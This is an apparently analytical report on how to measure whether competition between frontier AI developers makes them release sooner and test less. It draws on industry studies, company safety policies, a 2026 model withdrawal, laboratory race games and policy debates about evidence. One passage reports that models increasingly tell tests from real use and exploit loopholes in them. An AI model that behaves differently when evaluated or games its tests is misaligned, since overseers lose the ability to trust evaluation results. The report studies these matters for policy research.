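In a laboratory experiment by Kassab and Xie (2025), people competed in pairs in simulated patent races. They invested most when they were level with their rival and least when they were behind. So a company may react strongly to a rival when the gap between them is small and hardly at all when it is large. A team that averages the two situations could get an estimate that is wrong for both.

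### Drug companies and disk-drive makers

Two studies of real industries tested these ideas and reached different results.

For *Racing To Invest?* (1994), Cockburn and Henderson obtained confidential records from ten drug companies covering more than 17 years. The companies did about a quarter of the world's pharmaceutical research. The records showed spending on each narrow research programme, such as one class of blood-pressure drugs, so Cockburn and Henderson could compare companies pursuing the same goal.

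In a chapter of OHE's *Risk and Return* (1999), Cockburn explains the test by comparing drug research to a gold rush. If companies are racing, a promising discovery should make them all spend more at once, and each find by one company should leave fewer for its rivals. To allow for common shocks, the researchers identified the 100 most cited life sciences papers each year and treated them as possible triggers for a burst of investment.

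Neither prediction held. Companies' spending was weakly correlated with their rivals' spending, and the correlation disappeared once Cockburn and Henderson allowed for scientific opportunity. They also found no correlation between changes in companies' spending. The best predictor of a company's spending on a programme was its spending the year before. Rivals' success helped a company instead of hurting it. A company whose rivals were 10 percent more productive than average was about 2 percent more productive.

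The economist Gilbert notes an exception in a review of research on competition and innovation. In several of the analyses, one company's discovery led its rivals to spend more. Drug companies may therefore ignore each other's budgets but respond to proof that an idea works, much as AI companies did after OpenAI released o1.

Drug companies may still race in some cases despite this result. As Cockburn acknowledges, a company that falls far behind may give up, and averaging across companies could then hide others that speed up. Companies may also have settled into a balance in which each has already taken its rivals into account, leaving no reaction to observe. The study covered only drug discovery, and companies may compete differently when they test and sell drugs.

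*An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (Lerner, 1997) studied makers of computer disk drives from 1971 to 1988. Lerner ranked companies by how densely their best drive stored data, then recorded whether each company brought out a denser drive, how much denser it was and how long it took. Companies whose best drive had 25 to 74 percent of the density of the industry's best were the most innovative on all three measures. The leader was less likely to improve its drives, made smaller improvements and took longer to make them.

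This pattern fits a race in which followers chase the leader, but it has other explanations. Gilbert points out that improving is easier for a company in the middle of the field than for the leader. A leader also has sales of older products to protect. Igami, an economist at Yale, studied disk-drive makers from 1981 to 1998 and estimated that established companies' reluctance to take sales from their own older drives explained at least 51 percent of their delay in innovating after new entrants did. But Lerner found that the pattern was weaker among companies that made drives for their own use, where rivalry should matter less. This is harder to explain without some reaction to competitors.

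The industries themselves differ in ways that help to account for the results.

| | Drug research | Disk drives |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers measured | Spending on each research programme | The density of the drives each company sold |
| What the first company wins | A large share of sales, but not all: nine companies patented similar blood-pressure drugs within eight years of the first | Much higher profit margins, until a rival makes a denser drive |
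| How quickly a company can change course | Slowly, because budgets stay steady for three to five years | Faster, by bringing out a new drive |
| Result | No sign that companies match each other's spending | Companies behind the leader innovate most |

The findings are compatible, because a company can keep its research budget steady while timing its product releases to respond to a rival. Ideas spread in AI as they do in drug research, and customers can compare products and switch as they can with disk drives. A team should therefore test for reactions in research spending and product releases separately.

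*Is AI like disk drives?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains why the answer matters for safety. If followers innovate most, AI companies will tend to stay close together, and none will have a long enough lead to take time to make its systems safe. If followers fall so far behind that they give up, the leader will have that time, though it may not use it for safety.

### A test for AI companies

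The team should first write down whose moves it will examine, which company it expects to react, what that company would do differently and how soon. A company can cut prices or move a release date within days and reassign researchers within weeks, but changing how much computing power it buys takes months or years.

An *event study* compares what a company does just after a rival's surprise move with what it would otherwise have done. Planned release dates that the company has lodged with an auditor are good data for this. Suppose those dates slip by an average of five days a month when rivals do nothing surprising, with a standard deviation of ten days. In the months after eight surprise releases by rivals, they move earlier by an average of five days, a difference of ten days. The standard error, which is how far an average of eight months would typically stray by chance, is 10/√8, or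 about 3.5 days. The difference is nearly three times that, so it is unlikely to be a coincidence.

Smaller reactions would be hard to detect. The next table gives the smallest change that this kind of study would detect four times out of five, with the usual 5 percent limit on false alarms.

| Surprise moves by rivals | Smallest average change the study would usually detect |
|---|---|
| 4 | 14 days |
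| 8 | 10 days |
| 16 | 7 days |
| 32 | 5 days |

A company that brought its releases forward by five days whenever a rival surprised it would be cutting into its safety tests, but a team with only eight surprises to study would probably miss the shift.

To estimate Richardson's coefficients, the team can use a *lagged regression*, which predicts a company's change this month from what it and its rival were doing last month:

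change in x = k × (rival's level last month) − a × (own level last month) + g + c × (common shock) + error

The common shock could be the number of new chips delivered to the industry, with c measuring its effect. For the rival's level, the team should use what the company knew at the time. The company would eventually match a fraction k/a of a rival's slowdown.

Even a statistically significant result may be too imprecise to guide policy. Suppose the team estimates k at 0.10, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.18, and knows that a is 0.20. The reaction is clearly above zero, but the company might match anywhere from 10 to 90 percent of a slowdown. A government would want a narrower range before it relied on voluntary restraint.

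Few companies are near the frontier, and they have competed this way for only a few years. With 24 months of data on two companies, a study would usually detect a correlation only if it were about 0.55 or stronger, and the threshold would be higher if each month resembles the one before. For states, the correlation would have to be even stronger, nearly 0.8, to be detected in ten years of annual budgets. Regression is therefore unlikely to settle whether the United States and China react to each other. Dated records of what officials decided and what they had just learned about the other side are more promising.

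To guard against false positives, the team repeats the analysis on *placebo dates*, when rivals did nothing, to see how often it finds an equally large "reaction". If the real dates give a larger effect than all of 19 placebo sets, a result that extreme would arise by chance about one time in 20. With only nine placebo sets, the lowest chance the team could show is one in ten. The team can also run the analysis on the real dates for a company that buys the same chips but doesn't compete with the rival, such as a maker of weather-forecasting models. If that company also speeds up on those dates, the cause is probably the chips.

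A team should also look for effects in the weeks before each move. An effect that appears before the move usually points to a common shock, but a company may also act early because it expects a rival's release. Internal documents can distinguish between these explanations. A single message rescheduling a launch because of a rival's announcement can establish a reaction that the statistics are too weak to detect, but not how common such reactions are.

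### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026

A team could learn more from an event that changed one company's position for reasons unrelated to its rivals. Gilbert describes the ideal natural experiment as an outside, unforeseen event that suddenly changes the amount of competition and nothing else that affects innovation. Few events meet this standard. For example, in 1975 the US government made Xerox license more than 5,000 photocopier patents, and a wave of innovation followed as new competitors entered the market. But the microprocessor arrived in the same years, so no one can be sure how much of the innovation came from competition.

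The AI industry had a possible natural experiment in June 2026. On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic said it had to disable the models for every customer to comply, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing the national security concerns. Anthropic planned to begin restoring access the next day.

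The event's strengths are that it began suddenly, on a known date, and that Anthropic did not choose it. It also ended on a known date, so a team can check whether any change in rivals' conduct reversed when the models came back.

The team would need to state its predictions first, because theories disagree about what Anthropic's rivals should have done. If companies hurry because a competitor is ahead, the rivals should have slowed down when Anthropic's best models disappeared, for example by giving a planned release more testing. If companies mainly want customers, the rivals should have hurried to win over Anthropic's customers. Patent-race theory predicts that a follower tries harder when the gap closes.

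The biggest weakness is that the withdrawal lasted only 19 days. Suppose a rival would eventually match half of any change in Anthropic's position. At the pace of the earlier example, with a brake of 1 a year, the rival's change would have reached only about 2.5 percent of the size of Anthropic's by the time the models returned. For something it can adjust twelve times as fast, such as a release date, the figure is about 23 percent. Rivals may have reacted even less, because Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and said it hoped to restore access as soon as possible. The withdrawal therefore can't show whether competition drives the pace of research, though it might show whether competition affects prices and release dates.

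The order also affected rivals directly. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called it the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI, and Anthropic said the order did not specify the security concerns behind it. Any American company with a powerful model nearly ready had reason to fear the same treatment. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed a separate order setting up voluntary government checks of up to a month before a release. If a rival delayed a model in June, it may have done so because it feared government action, rather than because it felt less pressure from Anthropic.

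Anthropic had released Fable to the public only that week, so its rivals may still have been responding to the launch when the model became unavailable. A team would need the rivals' plans from before the launch, as well as from 11 June, to separate reactions to the launch from reactions to the model's removal. It should also check whether any rival changed its plans just before 12 June, which would suggest that news of the order had leaked.

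Some changes would look like strategy but have a simpler cause. If Anthropic's customers moved to OpenAI, OpenAI would have needed more of its chips to serve them, leaving fewer for research. Its research could have slowed even if nobody there had decided to slow it. Anthropic's own research may also have slowed, because its foreign staff lost access to the models. But its American staff may have kept using them, in which case Anthropic lost its market lead while keeping most of its research lead.

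The team could remove some of these problems by comparing, within each rival company, products that compete with Fable, such as coding tools, with products that don't, such as image generators. If a company brought its coding releases forward by six days and its image releases by four, only the two-day difference could reflect Anthropic's absence. The comparison is imperfect because a powerful coding model was also more likely than an image generator to attract a government order.

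Chinese developers offer a different check, since the US government could not order them to withdraw their own models. But they also lost access to Fable and the chance to learn from its answers, and they may have taken the order as a sign that the US would cut them off from future models. A burst of activity in China could therefore be a reaction to the US government and have little to do with Anthropic.

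The June withdrawal is worth studying mainly as the first of several similar cases. Court orders, data centre fires and late chip deliveries can also hold back one developer without its rivals having caused the delay. Longer interruptions would be the most informative, because developers would have time to change their research plans. If a team arranged now for several companies to keep dated copies of their plans, it would be ready to study the next interruption, whereas for June it has to ask the companies to reconstruct what they intended.

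## Measuring whether competition lowers safety

Suppose OpenAI brings a release forward by ten days because Anthropic has surprised it. It could save the ten days by shortening safety testing or launch preparations, but only shortening the testing would reduce its safety effort. A company can also cut safety tests to save money when no rival has done anything. A team therefore has to measure safety effort separately from speed, and then find out whether competition causes any change in it.

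### What to count

| Measure | What to record | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Days of testing | Time from when testers receive the finished model to the decision to release it | Automated tests get more done in a day |
| Staff and computing power | Both the amount and the share that go to safety | Companies decide what to call safety work |
| Tests skipped | Planned tests that nobody ran or finished | A company can plan fewer tests |
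| Promises dropped | Each weakened commitment, with its date | Vague promises are easy to keep |
| Incidents after release | Harmful failures, relative to how much people use the model | The worst failures are rare |

Amounts and shares can move in opposite directions. If a company goes from 100 safety staff out of 1,000 to 150 out of 3,000, it has 50 percent more safety staff, but their share of the workforce has fallen from 10 to 5 percent. The amount matters more if there is a fixed list of tests to run, while the share matters more if every new research project brings risks that someone has to check.

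A team should also compare testing time with how much the new model improves on the previous one. A model that gains 5 points on the Epoch index and is tested for 30 days gets six days of testing per point, while one that gains 2 points and is tested for 20 days gets ten days per point.

Incident counts come closest to measuring danger, but a clean record is weak evidence of safety. If a company makes 20 releases without a serious incident, the chance of one could still be as high as 14 percent per release, at the 95 percent confidence level.

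The most useful measure may be the number of serious problems that a company's own tests miss, which outsiders could count by running the full, slow set of tests on a random sample of released models. If a company has shortened its tests and they miss more problems than the longer ones did, it has become less careful; otherwise, it has become more efficient.

### Rushed work in structural biology

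The best evidence that competition lowers the quality of work comes from structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where scientists deposit the structures they have worked out. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit, and the archive has objective measures of quality.

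Hill and Stein combined three of these measures into an index. *Resolution* is the finest detail that the experimental data can show. *R-free* measures how well the finished model fits data that the scientist set aside while building it, about a tenth of the total. The third measure is the share of the protein's building blocks that join at physically unlikely angles.

The researchers could not observe how much each scientist feared being beaten, so they used the importance of the protein as a proxy. They measured importance by predicting how often other scientists would cite each structure, using only facts known before the work began, such as the organism and the number of earlier papers. As expected, more important proteins attracted more rivals. The chance that a second team was close to finishing the same structure was about 6 percent for proteins at the 10th percentile of predicted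 citations and about 10 percent for those at the 90th.

Scientists finished the important structures about two and a half months sooner than the unimportant ones, which typically took 1.8 years. The important structures were also 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If quality follows a bell curve, a structure that far below average is better than only 24 percent of the others.

Important proteins might be harder to work out. Controlling for molecule size reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth, and a gap of about 0.5 standard deviations remained between important and unimportant proteins studied by the same lead scientist.

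A stronger check used structural genomics groups, which receive public money to map as many kinds of protein as possible. They care less about being first, and publish papers on only 19 percent of their structures, compared with 83 percent for other scientists. If important proteins are harder to map, they should be harder for these groups too. Quality fell by about 0.26 standard deviations from unimportant to important proteins in the genomics groups, and by 0.65 among other scientists. Hill and Stein attribute the difference of about 0.4 to competition, and think this estimate is cautious because the genomics groups may also compete a little.

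The genomics groups also show why time is a poor measure of care. They took 0.6 years on average, compared with 1.7 for other scientists, and their structures were better. They worked on simpler proteins and usually did not write a paper.

One result fits the explanation less well. Structures that turned out to be in a race took about five months less than others, but their quality was almost the same. Hill and Stein explain that scientists rush because they fear a rival, and that whether a rival later appears is a poor measure of that fear. A poor measure would hide an effect on quality, but it should also hide the effect on time to about the same extent, and that effect was still clear.

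To get around the problem, they compared human proteins with those of other organisms. Human proteins attract more competition because of their medical uses, and are 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race. Work on them was two months faster and 0.2 standard deviations lower in quality. The comparison is valid only if competition is the only reason the quality of the work differs. Human proteins seem to be slightly less complex, which should have made the quality higher.

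Hill and Stein also ran an experiment in which they asked structural biologists to imagine a project. They told a randomly chosen group that another team was very likely working on the same thing, and told the rest that this was very unlikely. Biologists who expected a rival planned to spend 11 months on the project, compared with 17 for the others. They scored only 3.4 percent lower on an index of planned checks, but 5 to 10 percent lower on the most important checks, such as repeating the main experiment. Only 309 of about 3,000 biologists replied, and what people plan in a survey may differ from what they do, but results from other sciences were mostly in the same direction.

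A team that looked only at the months would have greatly overestimated how much checking these scientists gave up. A team that looked only at a fall in testing time at an AI company could make the same mistake.

### How much of the damage scientists repaired

Later work made up for most of the lost quality. When Hill and Stein replaced each original structure with the best version deposited afterwards, about three-quarters of the gap they attribute to competition disappeared. But the best version took an average of 4.1 years to appear, and scientists usually had to start again with new crystals, at a cost of about $120,000 per structure. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion.

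AI companies can also improve a model after releasing it. But they can't recall one that people have already downloaded, and later improvements would not undo a disaster that had already happened.

*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), a companion paper by Hill and Stein, found that scientists are worse off when a rival publishes first. According to a summary by iSchools, an association of university information schools, projects in second place were nearly 20 percent less likely to appear in a top journal. But structural biologists significantly overestimated both the chance of being beaten and how much they would lose. If AI developers make the same mistake, correcting it could make them more careful even if their incentives stay the same.

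Hill and Stein would expect similar results elsewhere under three conditions: competitors agree on which projects are valuable, losing is costly, and quality depends on steady effort. The first condition clearly holds for frontier AI. Whether the second holds depends on how long leads last. The third probably holds for safety testing, where people find more problems the longer they look, but less so for alignment research, where progress may depend on a new idea.

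### OpenAI's testing times

According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, safety testers had six months to examine GPT-4 before its release in 2023. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a launch date that May. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

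In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for testing new models from months to days. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) says that eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested models for it described the change. City AM adds that some researchers thought the company no longer tested rigorously for dangers such as help with biological weapons. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) covers the same story, so it adds no independent evidence.

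OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. That could explain why testing took fewer days, but not less rigorous tests for biological weapons. Repeating the full tests on the models released that year would help settle the matter. GPT-4 is also a weak baseline because it is a single model and was probably a larger step than most later models.

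OpenAI changed its safety policy in the same month. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI did promise not to release a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it had "sufficiently minimized" the risks. OpenAI's leaders decide what is sufficient after an internal safety group advises them. An outsider therefore can't tell from a release alone whether the company kept its promise.

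### Anthropic's dropped pause commitment

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pausing development if its models became more dangerous before it had adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives competition as the main reason. It argues that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

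Anthropic was unusually open about weakening a safety promise because of rivals, but its statement is weaker evidence that competition had already made it less careful. Anthropic writes in the policy that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, points out that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and weakened only its promises about future ones. From the second version on, the policy had also allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same level of danger without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever pause.

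In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons besides competition: its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, Washington had turned against regulation, and no company could build some of the strongest safeguards alone. Williams and Freund add that a company has a reason not to declare a model dangerous if doing so would force it to pause. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought that blaming competitive pressure oversimplified the decision but was not wrong.

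The new policy makes some of Anthropic's safety effort depend explicitly on its competitors. The promises below apply to "highly capable" models, which could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, as long as it keeps a significant lead |
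| Every competitor with such a model can make that case | To match or exceed their protection, and delay until it does |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

A company in a coordination game would make promises like these. But the first promise will rarely apply if leads are as short as the eight days of November 2026. The second requires strong evidence about every competitor, which Anthropic can't get without inspections or much more openness. If inspectors provided that evidence and Anthropic still refused to delay, it would have broken its promise, and a team would have good reason to doubt that fear of rivals had kept it from delaying before.

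Smaller changes to the policy are easy to miss. Anthropic lists three further versions between early April and late May 2026. In October 2024 it lengthened the gap between full evaluations from three months to six, because testing every three months left too little time to test thoroughly. In May 2025, the month it brought a stricter security standard into force, it narrowed that standard to exclude attacks by insiders with advanced skills or foreign backing, saying the dangers did not justify protecting against such attacks. Both changes weakened a promise, though the less frequent evaluations may have been better.

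### New safety work at OpenAI

OpenAI seems to have put more effort into safety during 2026. Its new monitoring uses extra computing power, and by November OpenAI required one review before a model could move from research to staff use and another before release. It had also begun working towards *safety cases*, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. Safety cases are common in aviation and nuclear power, but in September OpenAI called them an aspiration and admitted that making them as rigorous for AI would be hard.

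OpenAI added these measures while it was competing closely with Anthropic, so strong competition does not always reduce safety effort. OpenAI might still have increased its effort more without a rival. The total effect on safety is also unclear, because OpenAI's models were becoming more dangerous at the same time. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising its rules after its Astra model came close to a critical level of hacking ability.

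### Why the record does not isolate competition

Each change has at least one explanation besides competition.

| Change | How competition could explain it | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter tests at OpenAI, 2024 and 2025 | Pressure to release before rivals | Automation; smaller steps between models |
| Anthropic drops its pause commitment, February 2026 | Fear of falling behind | Unclear tests; politics; safeguards that no company could build alone |
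| OpenAI publishes a new governance framework, May 2026 | Customers may prefer a company that looks careful | New laws in California and the European Union |
| OpenAI adds monitoring and reviews, August to November 2026 | Pressure to match Anthropic's reputation for safety | The Hugging Face incident; more dangerous models |

OpenAI (2026) presented its May framework as a guide to how it meets legal requirements, and in August it attributed its new safeguards to the Hugging Face incident and Astra's abilities. Neither explanation was about rivals. But a company has little reason to admit that it tests less because of a competitor, and it benefits from presenting new precautions as its own idea.

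Hill and Stein could compare scientists who wanted to be first with genomics groups that cared less about it. AI has no good equivalent of those groups. Universities and non-profits build models without competing to reach the market first, but their models are far less capable and need fewer tests.

A team could instead ask companies to file their test plans with an auditor before each release, then check whether they drop more tests after a rival's surprise release than in quiet months, allowing for common shocks as in a study of release dates. If companies dropped 12 of 60 planned tests after surprises and 6 of 60 in quiet months, the difference would be 10 percentage points. Its standard error would be about 6.5 points, so it could easily be chance. With 200 tests in each group, the standard error would be about 3.5 points and the same difference would be convincing. The team would need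 more than 200 per group, though, because a company in a hurry may drop several tests from one release.

A company that expects strong competition all year may plan fewer tests from the start and then complete every one. The auditor should therefore also compare each plan with the plans for earlier models of similar capability.

### When competition could raise safety

Competition could also make companies more careful. A bank choosing between two AI systems will pay more for the one that is less likely to leak its customers' data. Researchers who worry about the risks may prefer to work for the more careful company, and a serious accident could drive both customers and researchers to a rival.

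Companies may also copy each other's precautions. Anthropic says its first safety policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar ones within a few months, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that now have one. This could be a "race to the top", but governments were also pressing companies for safety policies at the time, so some might have written one anyway.

Companies that copied Anthropic's commitments could now copy its decision to weaken them. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will treat that decision as an excuse to weaken their own. A team can check this by recording what each company promised before and after February 2026. If companies that had modelled their policies on Anthropic's dropped their pause commitments sooner than the others, that would be evidence of imitation.

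Competition is more likely to improve the kinds of safety that customers can see. Customers notice when a model gives dangerous medical advice or deletes their files, but they can't easily tell whether the company tested if the model would help someone make biological weapons, or how closely the company watches the models its own researchers use. A company under competitive pressure could spend more on visible safety and less on preventing catastrophes without changing its total safety budget, so a team should measure the two separately.

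### A race in the laboratory

Experiments can control conditions that no one can control in a real industry. In the AI race game mentioned earlier, Fernández Domingos and Han analysed the choices of 338 people they had recruited online.

1. Each player ran a company and competed against one other player.
2. In every round, both chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward by 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward by 1.5.
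3. They also earned points in each round. Safe development earned 1 point if the rival was safe and 0.6 if the rival was unsafe. Unsafe development earned 2.4 and 2.
4. Both players could see each other's last choice, progress and risk.
5. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.
6. Whoever had gone further won a prize of 100 points, and players who tied shared it.
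7. A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the player had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. With a maximum of 90 percent, someone who was unsafe in six rounds out of nine had a 60 percent chance of a setback.

These rules made a little unsafe development very attractive. Suppose the game lasts nine rounds and the rival is always safe. A player who is also always safe shares the prize and ends with 59 points. A player who is unsafe once finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize. Even with a maximum risk of 90 percent, that player has only a 10 percent chance of a setback and can expect about 99 points. With a maximum risk of 10 percent, the player can expect about 109. The game had the highest possible decisiveness, because a half-step lead won the whole prize, and changing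 the maximum risk made little difference to the value of a single unsafe choice.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two hypotheses before the experiment. They expected people to choose safe development more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected people's willingness to take risks, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict how often they chose unsafe development. The results supported neither hypothesis. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent version later.

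In 2,888 choices made after the first round, the clearest other pattern was that players tended to be unsafe after their rival had been. The coefficient was 0.61 and 0.64 in the two fullest versions of the analysis. This means that for a player who was level and had just been safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were 80 to 90 percent higher if the rival had been unsafe. An increase of that size would turn a 50 percent chance of being unsafe into about 65 percent.

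The evidence about falling behind is much weaker. Being behind was associated with more unsafe choices in the version that took account of each player's first-round choice (p = 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 threshold), but the result was not statistically significant in the other version (p = 0.113).

Both results also apply only when both players had just been safe. For a player who had just been unsafe against a safe rival, the estimated effect is the opposite, and each step ahead raises the odds of another unsafe choice by about 20 percent. That figure may be due to chance, but it doesn't fit a general rule that people take risks because they are losing. The paper's title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development*, overstates the findings.

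Even the stronger result may not be causal. As Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge, a rival's unsafe choice could itself be a response to something the player did two rounds earlier. They also kept the competition the same in every version of the game. Nobody played without a rival or for a shared prize, so the experiment can't show how much more safely people would have played with less competition.

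If players do copy each other, the finding is mildly encouraging, because they also tended to return to safe development after a rival had chosen it. But the players could see exactly what their rival had done, and AI companies usually can't.

### Patent races and simulation games

Fernández Domingos and Han point to an earlier experiment by the economist Zizzo (2002), in which people competed in a repeated patent race without knowing how fast their research would go. In a patent race, players decide how much to invest, and investing more speeds them up without reducing safety. Such experiments can test whether people try harder when a rival is close, as Kassab and Xie found, but not whether people who try harder also take fewer precautions.

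Gruetzemacher and colleagues have studied simulation games, in which people play company and government leaders in an imagined AI race. The players can negotiate, form alliances, keep secrets and break promises, so a game can reveal moves no one had thought of. But everyone plays in the same kind of race, and the people who design and run the game decide how dangerous the technology is and how much a lead is worth. If most games end in disaster, that may reflect these assumptions more than how real leaders would behave. Games are therefore better for finding hypotheses than for estimating how often companies cut corners on safety.

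None of these methods reproduces the stakes or the decision process of a real laboratory. In the online game, a setback harmed only the player who suffered it, while an AI accident could harm millions of people who had no say. This could make real developers more careful, if they care about those people, or less careful, if they don't have to pay for the damage. Laboratory staff also decide over months instead of seconds, and lawyers, regulators and colleagues can object.

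A team could come closer to measuring competition's effect on safety with another randomised survey of AI company staff. Staff would read the test plan for an imaginary new model and say which tests they would complete before releasing it. Half would be told that a rival was about to release a similar model, and the other half that no rival was within a year of releasing one. The team could then check the answers against the auditor's records of which tests companies actually drop.

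## Deciding when there is enough evidence to intervene

An auditor might need a year or more of records to show whether companies drop safety tests when a rival surprises them, and governments may have to choose an intervention before then. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may entrench an intervention that doesn't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

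Waiting doesn't always bring better evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable pre-release testing became harder in the year before their report, because more models could distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in them. A regulator who delayed a decision in early 2025 to wait for clearer test results might have got less trustworthy ones.

### The argument over evidence

People who want evidence first worry most about rules that are hard to undo. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, in 2024, he said that regulation must rest on empirical evidence and science. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, an essay published that year by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, argues that before governments adopt highly committal policies, the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard". The missile gap supports this view,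 because American planners relied on estimates of Soviet missile numbers that were far too high.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies that industries have often used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and similar arguments delayed action on acid rain, ozone depletion and climate change. A clean record can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which completed nine missions before it exploded in 1986.

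Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the essay's seventeen authors had ties to technology businesses that the essay didn't list. That is a reason to check the essay's argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

The most useful part of the reply is its distinction between *substantive* rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, and *process* rules, which limit how they do it. For example, a ban on a food ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Thin evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules, because they produce evidence.

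Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures, including a register of frontier models, independent risk assessments, reports on computing power, protection for whistleblowers and compulsory incident reports. In February 2025 they found that Britain and the United States had each fully adopted only one, a government institute for AI. They add that without such rules companies have a reason not to write dangers down, because lawyers could use the documents against them in court. If so, some of the records needed to study the race will never exist unless a rule requires them.

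Process rules have drawbacks too. Casper and colleagues consider the main drawback of a compulsory register to be some unnecessary paperwork. In a close race, a more serious drawback is that competitors who learn how close they are may cut their precautions. Casper and colleagues' plan partly deals with this by sending full documents to the authorities and only redacted versions to the public.

The two sides agree about a lot. Bommasani's essay also called for a register, incident reports and monitoring, though Casper and colleagues complain that it gave regulators no particular role in them. Bommasani and co-authors have since asked governments to protect outside researchers from legal threats, and favoured agreeing in advance how to respond to particular evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises what AI researchers around the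 world agree on, also calls for reporting systems that generate evidence. The two sides still disagree mainly about substantive rules, such as limits on speed.

A research team could easily become a party to that dispute. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of evidence submitted to US agencies, distinguishes *issue advocates*, who use evidence to narrow the choice of policies, from *honest brokers*, who use it to widen that choice. To be an honest broker, a team should explain what its findings imply for every intervention under discussion, including those it dislikes.

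### What a study is worth

A government can help settle whether to gather more evidence by calculating the value of information, which is how much a study improves the expected result of a decision. In this illustrative example, a government must choose between assurance, such as inspections that show each developer what the others are doing, and enforcement, such as a licence with heavy penalties. It thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the developers are in a coordination game and a 40 percent chance that they are in a prisoner's dilemma. The table shows by how many percentage points each policy reduces the chance of a catastrophe.

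| Policy | Coordination game (60%) | Prisoner's dilemma (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance | 10 | −2 | 5.2 |
| Enforcement | 4 | 8 | 5.6 |

Assurance does slight harm in a prisoner's dilemma, since a developer that knows its rival is being careful can take advantage.

A government that acts now should choose enforcement, which has an expected value of 5.6. If it first ran a perfect study, it would choose assurance in a coordination game and enforcement in a prisoner's dilemma, for an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2.

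Real studies sometimes misidentify the game. For a study that is right 80 percent of the time, whichever game it is, the calculation has three steps.

1. The study points to a coordination game with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.56. That result is right 86 percent of the time, so assurance is worth about 8.3.
2. It points to a prisoner's dilemma with probability 0.44. That result is right 73 percent of the time, so enforcement is worth about 6.9.
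3. Weighting the two values by their probabilities gives 7.68.

This is 2.08 points more than acting now would yield, so waiting for the study is better only if the delay and the study together subtract less than 2.08 points.

The study is worth this much because the government starts close to the point where its choice would change. Assurance becomes the better policy once the chance of a coordination game passes 62.5 percent. If the government thought that chance was 90 percent, a result pointing to a prisoner's dilemma would lower it only to 69 percent. The government would still choose assurance, so the study would be worth nothing. In this example, a study that is right 80 percent of the time can change the decision only if the starting probability is between about 29 and 87 percent.

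The value of a study also depends on how much harm a wrong choice would do. If assurance in a prisoner's dilemma added 10 points to the risk instead of 2, the value of the same study would fall from 2.08 to 1.44, because acting on a wrong result would do more damage.

### How long to wait

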